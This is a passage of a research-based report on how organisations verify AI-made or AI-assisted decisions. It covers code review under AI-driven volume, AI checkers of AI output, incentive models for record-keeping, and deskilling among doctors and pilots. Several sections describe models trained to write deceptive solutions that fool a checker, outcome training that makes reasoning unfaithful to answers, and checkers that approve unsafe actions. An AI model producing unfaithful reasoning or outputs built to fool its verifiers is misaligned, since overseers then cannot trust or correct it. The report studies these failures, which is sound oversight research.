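The best data on such queues come from software development. A programmer submits a set of changes as a *pull request*, and a colleague normally reviews it before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

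By April 2026, active developers were each submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. AI may not account for all of that increase, and the researchers cautiously estimate that it multiplied submissions by 1.46. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

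Reviewers mostly coped by approving more without comment. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, which, together with the growth in volume, implies that the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

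He and colleagues conclude from the waiting times that the company kept going by sending less work through detailed review, and that it did not get faster at reviewing. Before the surge, 90 percent of the pull requests that received a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That limit rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, the same figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell.

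Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the end than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They went through no more rounds of revision than the others, so extra rework probably does not explain the delay, although the AI-written changes may have been harder in ways the data do not capture.

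He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. They describe the merge rate as "essentially flat", though it slipped from 91 to 85 percent, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. These measures would miss defects nobody had noticed yet, and lenient reviewers can keep a merge rate high.

Roughly as Catalini and colleagues predict, the company did not wait for people to check everything. But it replaced much of the human review with AI review, so the work still received some checking. The company also set no limits on spending for AI tools, which made it an unusually favourable place for AI.

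Most of the merges were AI-assisted decisions, because a person approved code that AI had helped to write. Late in the study, the company began merging some pull requests after AI review and automatic approval, which comes close to autonomous decision-making. The author may still have read the code before submitting it, whereas nobody at the insurer reads a claim that the system settles alone.

AI tools let programmers produce far more code for their colleagues to review, but the number of claims the insurer receives depends on its customers. The insurer's review queue would therefore be more likely to grow because it had cut reviewers than because AI had created more work.

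### Faster merges without review

Other studies suggest that less human review is common, though not universal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with it. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

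Some evidence seems to contradict the delays He and colleagues found. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agent-written pull requests merge faster on average than human-written ones, possibly because they make smaller and more focused changes. Speed may also come from skipping review, which removes the wait for a reviewer. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people produced with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review, and that they closed faster than those people or AI produced alone.

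### Much more code, somewhat more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked beyond review to the finished product. They followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The tools included autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision and agents that work alone until a task is finished. With all these tools combined, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180 percent, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50 percent, and releases of finished versions by 30 percent.

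The gap between 180 and 30 percent is slightly misleading because the release figure excludes agents that work alone. Supervised agents have figures for every stage, and their gains still shrink a great deal between writing code and releasing it. Lines of code rose by 741 percent, commits by 109 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, much of it human. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and the effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by the factor

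*G* = [*θA*^ρ + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/ρ), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how strongly a stage responds to a small increase in its input, and *σ* measures how easily more of that input can replace effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, so *ρ* = −3. With these values, doubling the code would raise the next stage's output by 43 percent. Even unlimited code could raise it by no more than 59 percent, because somebody still has to turn the code into a working change.

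This calculation does not establish that reviewers are the bottleneck, because Demirer and colleagues chose the value of *σ* to match the shrinking gains and did not measure how long reviews took. Anything else that held back the later stages could produce a similar pattern.

### Review, demand or something else

There is good evidence that review caused delays at the company He and colleagues studied, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between code and releases. Most of the company's extra pull requests did merge. A developer working alone on GitHub may need nobody's approval but still has to decide what to build, test it and prepare it for users. Release counts are also a crude measure, because a team that publishes monthly makes twelve releases a year however much each one contains.

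Once software is released, demand probably matters more than code review. According to Demirer and colleagues, the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings new apps collected in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Many of the new apps may be poor, or users may not have time to discover them. The researchers could not tell which, but neither explanation involves a shortage of code reviewers.

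Evidence from outside software is thin. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times, with 21 to 36 participants each time, and concluded in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* that the bottleneck had moved from finding solutions to verifying them. On the most complex of four maths problems, 47.8 percent of answers were correct, and participants' belief in their answers exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. Participants used ChatGPT for advice, so the study concerns AI-assisted work. It had no control group, and overconfidence is not the same as delay. If anything, people who wrongly trust an answer may check it too quickly.

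### Using AI to check AI

An insurer that cannot hire enough reviewers might use a second AI system to check the first. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested how well AI agents review code. They gave the agents 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects and 800 from a large company's private code. Each change contained a bug that people had confirmed, but the agents were not told about the bugs.

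On the open-source changes, the best agent identified the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9 percent of the time, up from a best result of 47.7 percent five months earlier. It also caught 64.2 percent of the bugs that people had found only after the merge, so it could add to human review. Performance fell by up to 25.5 percent on the private code, where the agents more often needed to understand the rest of the project. The scores count bugs found and do not penalise false alarms. Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more low-severity problems, but not more high-severity ones, and saved them no time.

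A second checker helps much less if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose the insurer's AI makes 20 errors and each automated checker catches 80 percent of them. One checker leaves 4 errors on average, and two leave 0.8 if they miss errors independently. But if 10 of the errors come from misread invoices, and both checkers read the same faulty text, they miss all 10. If each still catches 80 percent of the other errors independently, one checker leaves 12 errors on average and two leave 10.4.

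In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this problem on simulated autonomous actions, such as restarting jobs and changing access rights. Two AI checkers both had to approve an action before it went ahead. When two different models read data from the same source, which could be out of date, they approved 62.9 percent of unsafe actions. When one used an independent source, they approved 22.9 percent. Overall, changing the source reduced wrong approvals by 40.9 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for changing the model.

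The models were small, and the benefit of a separate source did not reappear in a further test with financial documents. Still, the result suggests that buying a checker from a different AI company may not be enough. An insurer could have the checker read the original scan of a vet's invoice, or ask the clinic for its own copy, so that the check does not depend on text the first system extracted.

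A cautious checker can also reject sound work. In the same experiment, one of the models working alone with the independent source rejected 62.8 percent of the safe actions. If an insurer sends every rejection to a person, a cautious checker can recreate the queue it was supposed to remove. Suppose the checker flags 14 of the 20 wrong claims and 5 percent of the 980 sound ones. One reviewer then receives 63 claims a day, and each takes about 28 minutes on average, including the wait. If the checker flags 7 percent of the sound claims, she receives about 83 a day, which is 3 more than she can check, so the queue grows every day.

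## Do record requirements change decisions, and when do they pay?

A firm can measure the delay that record-keeping adds, such as time spent in a queue or on a cryptographic proof, but requiring records may also change the decisions themselves. People who must justify every decision may choose the option that is easiest to justify, and developers may train AI systems that do the same. Records can also save time, for example by letting a firm settle a dispute in an hour instead of a month.

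### An expert who wants to look skilled

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, models an expert who cares only about her employer's assessment of her ability. The employer always learns whether her decision turned out to be right, and Prat asks whether it should also see what she decided.

His numerical example could describe a fraud investigator at an insurer. Half of the claims she receives are fraudulent, and she is as likely to be skilled as not. A skilled investigator recognises every fraudulent claim but can only guess about honest ones. An unskilled investigator guesses about every claim.

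If the insurer sees only whether the investigator was right, her best strategy is to follow her own judgement. She is then right 5/8 of the time on average, because a skilled investigator is right about three quarters of claims and an unskilled one about half.

Now suppose the insurer also sees each decision and expects her to follow her judgement. The table shows the probability the insurer would then assign to her being skilled, starting from 1/2.

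| Her decision | The claim was fraudulent | The claim was honest |
|---|---|---|
| "Fraudulent" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "Honest" | 0 | 1/2 |

Calling a claim fraudulent never makes her look worse than calling it honest and may make her look much better, so she has a reason to do it even when she thinks the claim is honest. The insurer can work this out too, so the arrangement breaks down. In the outcome Prat predicts, she makes the same decision on every claim, is right half the time, and reveals nothing about her skill.

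This happens because skill shows in only one kind of case. If a skilled investigator also recognised at least three quarters of the honest claims, she could follow her judgement while being observed, and her decisions would help the insurer assess her. Prat also finds that an employer can observe decisions more freely when it often learns their outcomes, because an expert who ignores her own judgement risks being proved wrong. An insurer that grades reviewers on their logged decisions should therefore wait until it knows which decisions were right.

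Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that observing outcomes may also lower the employer's welfare when some errors do more damage than others. Suppose a claim has a 60 percent chance of being fraudulent, but refusing an honest claim does ten times as much damage as paying a fraudulent one. The insurer should pay, but an investigator who wants to be proved right will refuse.

Being observed may also discourage people from changing their minds. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, which models committees, predicts that members whose discussions and votes are both visible will vote for their original view, and that less able members will do so even when they have come to believe it is wrong. A reviewer whose first note goes into a permanent log might likewise hesitate to correct it.

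*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* points out that these models leave out effort. In an earlier model by the economist Bengt Holmström, people work harder the more their employer sees. A reviewer who would otherwise approve claims unread may start reading them if the insurer logs how she handles each one, and the benefit could outweigh the harm from any conformism.

Evidence from real workplaces is at most suggestive. Prat cites a comparison of US investment funds in which pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although professional investors monitored the pension funds more closely. Conformism could explain that, but so could other differences between the funds.

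The models describe human experts, so they apply most directly to people who make decisions with AI assistance or review decisions that AI makes on its own. An AI system has no career to protect, but if a developer trains it on reviewers' approval, the training will favour decisions that reviewers readily approve, whether or not those decisions are right.

### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, describe a distortion that doesn't depend on reputation. Suppose a claims handler divides her day between writing justifications, for *t*₁ hours, and phoning vets to check invoices, for *t*₂ hours. In a simple version of their model, the burden of work on her depends only on the total, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂). If an extra hour of writing earns her *b*₁ and an extra hour of phoning earns her *b*₂, she will do both only if

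*b*₁ = *b*₂ = *C*′(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

The insurer can count justifications but cannot tell a careful phone call from a careless one, so *b*₂ is zero. Any bonus for justifications then makes her stop phoning. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do better to pay a fixed salary, provided people do some of each task without a bonus. Real handlers also care about doing the job well, so they would probably not stop phoning entirely.

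Something similar can happen when developers train language models. They often reward a model for correct answers and ignore the reasoning it writes first. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut its reasoning short to see whether its answer changed, and asked a second model whether the reasoning alone pointed to a clear answer. Training made the answers depend less on the reasoning in 19 kinds of puzzle, and made the reasoning point less clearly to an answer in 17.

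When Yu and colleagues also rewarded these two properties, the model's reasoning improved and its accuracy stayed the same. They fixed the problem by measuring the neglected part of the work, which is easier to do for a puzzle than for a phone call to a vet.

### Simple lending models and audited ones

A regulator that cannot follow a complex model might allow lenders to use only simple ones. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, compare this rule with auditing complex models. They used about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012 to simulate a lender that approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 85 percent. Nobody reviews individual cases in the simulation, so it resembles autonomous decision-making.

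The simple model is a linear regression on five variables, while the complex one uses 518. To audit the complex model, the regulator summarises the model's scores with a regression on five variables and requires the coefficients to match values it has chosen. A general audit uses the five variables that best predict repayment. The regulator in this test wants to reduce the gap in approval rates between minority applicants and others, so a targeted audit uses the five variables that best predict which group an applicant belongs to.

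| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

Restricting the lender to a simple model raised its prediction error by 18 percent. The targeted audit raised it by 10 percent and almost closed the gap. Blattner and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical model, the audit serves the regulator better whenever the difference between what the lender and the regulator want is easier to summarise than the regulator's ideal model.

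Their second test gives a more mixed result. Here the regulator cares about prediction errors in a recession, which were lower under the targeted audit (0.156) than with the lender's simple model (0.196). But the lender gives errors in good times a weight of 80 percent. On the reported figures, its weighted error was 0.131 under the targeted audit and 0.123 with the simple model, so the lender would have preferred the simple model.

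A targeted audit also requires the regulator to know what it is looking for. An auditor who suspects that an insurer refuses too many claims for older dogs can choose variables that would reveal this, but an auditor with no particular suspicion has to use the general audit.

### Training a model to give checkable answers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on school maths problems. When they rewarded only correctness, the solutions became hard to follow, and people given 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate.

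The researchers then added a much smaller model as a checker. In an honest role, the large model practised writing correct solutions that the checker would accept. In a deceptive role, it practised writing wrong ones that would fool the checker. The checker learned from both. People became better at judging the solutions from the honest role, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60 percent for the model trained with the checker and 80 percent for the other.

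Kim and Lee avoided most of this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a checkable form. Accuracy was 57.0 percent before rewriting and 56.9 percent after, compared with 22.3 percent for their version of the older method. They suspect the older method did worse partly because its model could not reason before writing its solution. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

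Having a second model write the justification afterwards suits maths problems, where a valid argument is enough. When a claim is refused, however, that justification may not give the real reason for the refusal.

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model when other models could continue its partial reasoning and reach the same answer. Training with this reward alone lowered average accuracy by 3.2 percentage points for one model and 2.2 for another. Adding separate training on correct answers raised both models above their original accuracy, but they remained about 1.0 and 1.6 points less accurate than the same models trained only for correctness.

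A justification can also fail to help the person who reads it. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9 percent when they also saw the model's justification. The study is too small to show that justifications do harm, but it provides no evidence that they helped.

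In larger tests with AI judges, Zhu and colleagues found that justifications from more accurate models tended to help judges less in telling right answers from wrong ones. Outside information did help, such as a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem. An insurer might therefore gain more from attaching the clinic's own copy of an invoice to the record than from asking its AI for a longer explanation.

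These experiments used puzzles, maths and exam questions with known answers. Judging a finished answer resembles reviewing a decision an AI made on its own, but the experiments don't show how much accuracy an insurer would lose by requiring its claims decisions to be checkable.

### What a good record can save

Suppose 1 percent of the insurer's claims lead to a dispute, and a good record saves a handler 45 minutes of working out what happened. At 40 euros an hour, the record saves 30 euros per dispute, or an average of 30 cents per claim. A signed log entry should cost far less than that. Solberg's execution proof would also cost less, at about 6 cents. But it would save the 45 minutes only if the dispute was about which model had run.

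Records can also speed up repairs. Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when a database carries out an AI agent's request but the connection breaks before the agent receives confirmation, so the agent cannot tell whether the action went through. If each request has an identifier and the database records it, the agent can safely resend the request because the database will detect the duplicate. This prevented duplicate actions in their tests. An insurer without such identifiers would have to look up each uncertain payment or risk paying twice.

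An organisation may also delegate more if it can check the results. In the lending study, the regulator could permit a complex model because it had a way to audit the model. Zheng and colleagues simulated autonomous actions using a controller that chose which checks to run on each action and could refer the action to a person. On the main test, agents safely completed 38.2 percent of tasks without a person, and 1.9 percent of tasks ended in an unsafe action. The unsafe share rose to between 16 and 26 percent with types of fault that were missing from the controller's training. An organisation that delegates more because its checks worked well last year could therefore be unprepared for a new kind of error.

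### The Post Office Horizon case

Records shorten disputes only if both sides can use and challenge them. In 1999, the UK's Post Office began to introduce Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches under contract, had to cover certain losses at their branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded repayment and prosecuted about 700 people between 1999 and 2015. Many of them said the software was wrong.

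Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Sub-postmasters needed technical records to show otherwise, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held them, and the Post Office often failed to disclose what it should have. In 2019, the High Court found that errors in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

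Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. Her case took more than ten years from start to finish, even though Horizon had produced the figures against her almost at once.

The Horizon case is relevant to AI decisions and AI advice because an organisation can treat any automated record as proof, although Horizon was ordinary accounting software and people decided whom to prosecute. A hash chain might have exposed some of the remote changes, but it would also have preserved a shortfall created by a software error. The sub-postmasters needed access to the error reports and an independent expert who could interpret them.

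### Evidence from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

There are no studies yet of mandatory records for AI decisions, but economists have studied a comparable duty in accounting. Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting. It also introduced a requirement that an outside auditor report on that assessment. One such control is a rule that a second person must approve large payments. Companies have to document that their controls work.

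US companies could delay complying with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) if the shares held by outside investors were worth less than 75 million dollars. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this threshold to compare companies of similar size that did and did not have to comply. The comparison has to allow for companies that deliberately stayed below the limit.

Iliev found that compliance led companies to report earnings more conservatively, as the law intended. It also raised their costs, including audit fees, and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. Managers may have overstated profits before they had to comply. They may also have started choosing figures that were easier to defend, which would be a distortion that record requirements can cause.

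Market value measures the effect on shareholders and leaves out benefits to others, such as a bank that avoids lending to a badly run company. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on small companies. The study shows that a duty to document controls can be expensive even when each record costs little to write, because companies must design and test the controls and pay auditors. It did not involve AI or measure how long individual decisions took.

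### When a check pays

A firm can compare the cost of a check with the losses it prevents. If a share *e* of claims is wrong, a reviewer finds a share *d* of those errors, and each error found saves *L* euros, then the expected saving per claim is *edL*. On the other side are the cost of the review, *r*, and the cost of the delay, *w*. False alarms add to the cost when the reviewer wrongly stops a share *f* of the sound claims, at *a* euros each. The check pays if

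*edL* > *r* + *w* + (1 − *e*)*fa*.

For the insurer with a 2 percent error rate whose reviewers find 80 percent of errors, each review costs 4 euros and the delay costs another 5. Reviewers also wrongly stop 5 percent of sound claims at 20 euros each, which adds 0.98 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.98 euros per claim checked and brings the total cost to 9.98 euros. If a wrong claim costs *L* euros, a review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × *L* = 0.016*L*, so it pays only if *L* is more than 9.98/0.016, or about 624 euros.

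The break-even loss depends heavily on which claims people check and how well they check them. The last two rows use the earlier example, in which the AI system flags 100 of the day's 1,000 claims and the flagged claims contain 12 of the 20 errors.

| Claims that people check | Share that are wrong | Errors found | Break-even loss per wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 80% | €624 |
| All, after reviewers' skill declines | 2% | 60% | €832 |
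| The 100 flagged claims | 12% | 80% | €103 |
| The other 900 claims | 0.9% | 80% | €1,405 |

If a typical error costs 300 euros, the insurer should check only the flagged claims, plus a small random sample of the others to estimate the error rate. Checking after payment avoids the 5-euro cost of delay but recovers only part of the loss. If the insurer recovered half of it, the break-even loss for checking every claim would be about 620 euros, almost the same as for checking before payment.

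Zheng and colleagues build a similar comparison into their controller. For each situation, it chooses the set of checks with the lowest value of *c* − 4*q* + *νr*, where *c* is the cost of the checks, *q* is the share of tasks that agents complete safely without a person, *r* here is the rate of unsafe actions, and *ν* is the weight given to unsafe actions. The costs are in assumed units, so the results do not show what a real firm would spend.

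Their live tests also show why the detection rate *d* can be lower than a firm expects. If someone revokes an approval between the check and the action, even a perfect reviewer will have approved something that is no longer allowed. Having the database recheck all the conditions in the same step as the action left no unsafe actions in 216 trials. An insurer could do this for a payment limit or an approval, but not for a judgement about a dog's illness.

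The formula uses average losses and counts only the errors that a check finds. It leaves out what the insurer learns about its AI system from checking, and any loss of accuracy if staff or developers start to favour decisions that are easy to defend.

### When other people bear the loss

The rule gives a different result if the insurer bears only part of the loss. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1,000 euros, of which 200 falls on the insurer and 800 on the customer. For the two together, a check saves 16 euros per claim and costs 9.98, a net gain of 6.02 euros. The insurer saves only 3.20 euros, so it loses 6.78 euros on each check and has a reason not to make it. If it skips the checks on 1,000 claims a day, the insurer and its customers are together 6,020 euros a day worse off.

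If the insurer bears a share *s* of the loss and the whole cost of checking, it will choose to check only when the total loss per wrong claim exceeds 624/*s* euros. With a share of 20 percent, the threshold is about 3,120 euros. When customers do not challenge a wrong refusal, the insurer's share may be negative, meaning that it gains from the error.

Catalini and colleagues call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". In this example, society can afford the checks, and they are unprofitable only for the insurer, which decides whether to make them. A regulator could require the checks or make the insurer compensate customers in full. Full compensation would give the insurer a reason to check without being told to, because it would gain 6.02 euros per check.

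A firm can also check too much when its customers bear some of the costs. If customers bear the 5-euro cost of delay and the insurer bears all other costs and the full loss from errors, the insurer's break-even loss falls from 624 to about 311 euros. It would then delay claims with potential losses of 400 or 500 euros, even though the wait would cost customers more than the checks saved the insurer.

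## Do experienced people lose skill when AI takes over?

The reviewers' loss of skill in the insurer example was an assumption, and Bainbridge inferred such a loss from the principle that unused skills fade. Experiments support that principle for newly learned skills. The direct evidence on experienced professionals who work with AI comes mainly from colonoscopy. A Polish study found that unaided performance fell, while a Norwegian study found no significant change.

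### How quickly unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from studies in which people learned a task, stopped practising and later took another test. They measured the loss as

*d* = (*M*₂ − *M*₁)/*s*,

where *M*₁ is the average score just after training, *M*₂ is the average after the break, and *s* is the standard deviation of scores within the groups. A value of −1 means that the average person has fallen by one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, she now does worse than about 84 percent of people did just after training.

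The average loss was 0.95 standard deviations. People lost more on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (1.15), than on physical ones (0.75). They also lost about three times as much on tasks scored for accuracy (1.00) as on tasks scored for speed (0.32). A claims handler who returns to work she has not done for a year might therefore work at close to her old pace but make more mistakes, and a manager who counts only finished claims would not notice them.

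These averages do not form a forgetting curve. The loss was about 1.0 after breaks of one to seven days but only 0.65 after one to three months, presumably because the studies of short and long breaks used different tasks. The estimate of 1.3 to 1.4 for breaks of more than a year comes from just three results.

A newer review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combines 1,344 results and estimates that people lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. A trainee who improved from 50 to 80 percent correct would fall to 65 percent after 6.5 months without practice. The review covers only skills that involve movement, so its estimates apply more to assembling equipment than to judging a claim. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of workplace training, also links greater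 mental demands to greater loss.

Experienced staff probably forget more slowly than these figures suggest. About 88 percent of the results that Arthur and colleagues combined came from laboratories, where people had typically only just learned the task. Continuing to practise a task after learning it, known as overlearning, slows forgetting, and a claims handler with ten years' experience has done a great deal of it. The participants also stopped practising completely, whereas an insurer's handlers still receive the cases that the AI cannot settle.

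None of this research tested AI, though a complete break from a task resembles autonomous decisions more than AI-assisted ones.

### Airline pilots without their instruments

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues examined how automation had affected pilots' ability to fly by hand. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and counted the tasks in which a pilot strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

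The pilots flew first with the autopilot, then by hand while following the computer's steering instructions, and finally from the basic instruments alone. They could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of that position was "flat-out intellectual work".

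The pattern matches the laboratory finding that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. But the study had no scores from before the pilots began to rely on automation, so some may never have been good at tracking their position. Sixteen pilots are also too few to show how common the problem is.

Long experience does not seem to fully protect even manual control skills. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew a precision approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. Pilots who fly more often may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the amount of practice.

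An autopilot steers without the pilot approving each movement, so it is more like an autonomous system than an adviser. But the pilot still chooses the route and watches the flight, and a map display only provides information. A claims handler with a weakness like the pilots' might still be able to fill in every form but struggle to work out which policy clause decides the case.

The evidence on whether older tools weaken their users' skills is mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which habitual use of satellite navigation predicted a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. It also cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which students who used calculators became better at mathematics. Those students were still learning and had lessons alongside the calculator, so the result is only weak evidence that experts who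 stop doing a task will keep their skill.

### Unaided colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can assist by marking suspected growths on the screen, but the doctor decides what to examine and remove. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

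*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the software was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the software was introduced, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to it. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

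Before the software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which means about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000 examinations.

The study also reports the result as an odds ratio. The odds of finding an adenoma were 226/569, or 0.40, before the software and 145/503, or 0.29, afterwards, a ratio of 0.73. After adjustment for differences between doctors and for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89.

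### Other explanations for the fall

The doctors became much busier at about the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. A doctor with more patients may inspect each one more quickly, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on inspection times.

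The patients also changed. More of them were men, which should have raised the detection rate, and they were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for sex and age but did not know why 37 percent of the patients had come for an examination.

In the second period, doctors using the AI software found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of examinations, below the 28.4 percent they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Something may therefore have lowered detection in examinations both with and without AI. Doctors may have lost skill, with the software only partly making up for it, but a heavier workload or a change in patients could also explain the drop.

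Much of the fall in the detection rate came from a few doctors. The five women's rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's went from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The centres with the highest rates at the start also fell the most. Unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nothing has changed, so part of the decline may be a return to normal.

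Margondai and colleagues report another published objection, that two related measures did not fall significantly. This objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This 20 percent drop is nearly the same in relative terms as the drop in the detection rate, but the study was too small to rule out chance for that measure. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did stay the same. Doctors who had become less attentive might miss mostly small growths, so this is compatible with the drop in the detection rate.

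### Lost skill or less attention

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for such a quick change. The doctors had decades of experience, and in the second period they still did almost half of their examinations without AI, which is more practice than anyone in the laboratory studies kept up.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who get used to such support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI, and another in which doctors became worse at finding breast cancer when they expected AI support. If this explanation is right, the doctors could still have found the adenomas but did not look as carefully.

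The patient is no better off either way, but the difference matters to an employer. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully may recover as soon as she knows the software is gone for good, while one who has lost the skill needs retraining.

### A Norwegian test after the AI was gone

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Together they did 5,013 examinations. Seven of the doctors were less experienced, so their results are mainly evidence about how newcomers learn. The other six had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study.

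The table compares these six with the Polish doctors.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Unaided examinations | 795 before, 648 after | 1,075 before, 1,045 after |
| Time of the second test | Days without AI, while AI was in use | After AI had been removed |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
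| Rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Rate afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Odds ratio | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), adjusted | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), not adjusted for patients |

Pedersen and colleagues report no deskilling. Of the six experienced doctors, three did worse at the end than at the start and three did better.

### How large a loss remains possible

A result that is not statistically significant can still leave room for a loss that matters. The lower end of the Norwegian interval is an odds ratio of 0.76. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp at the start were 304/771, or 0.394. Multiplying by 0.76 gives odds of 0.300, which correspond to a detection rate of

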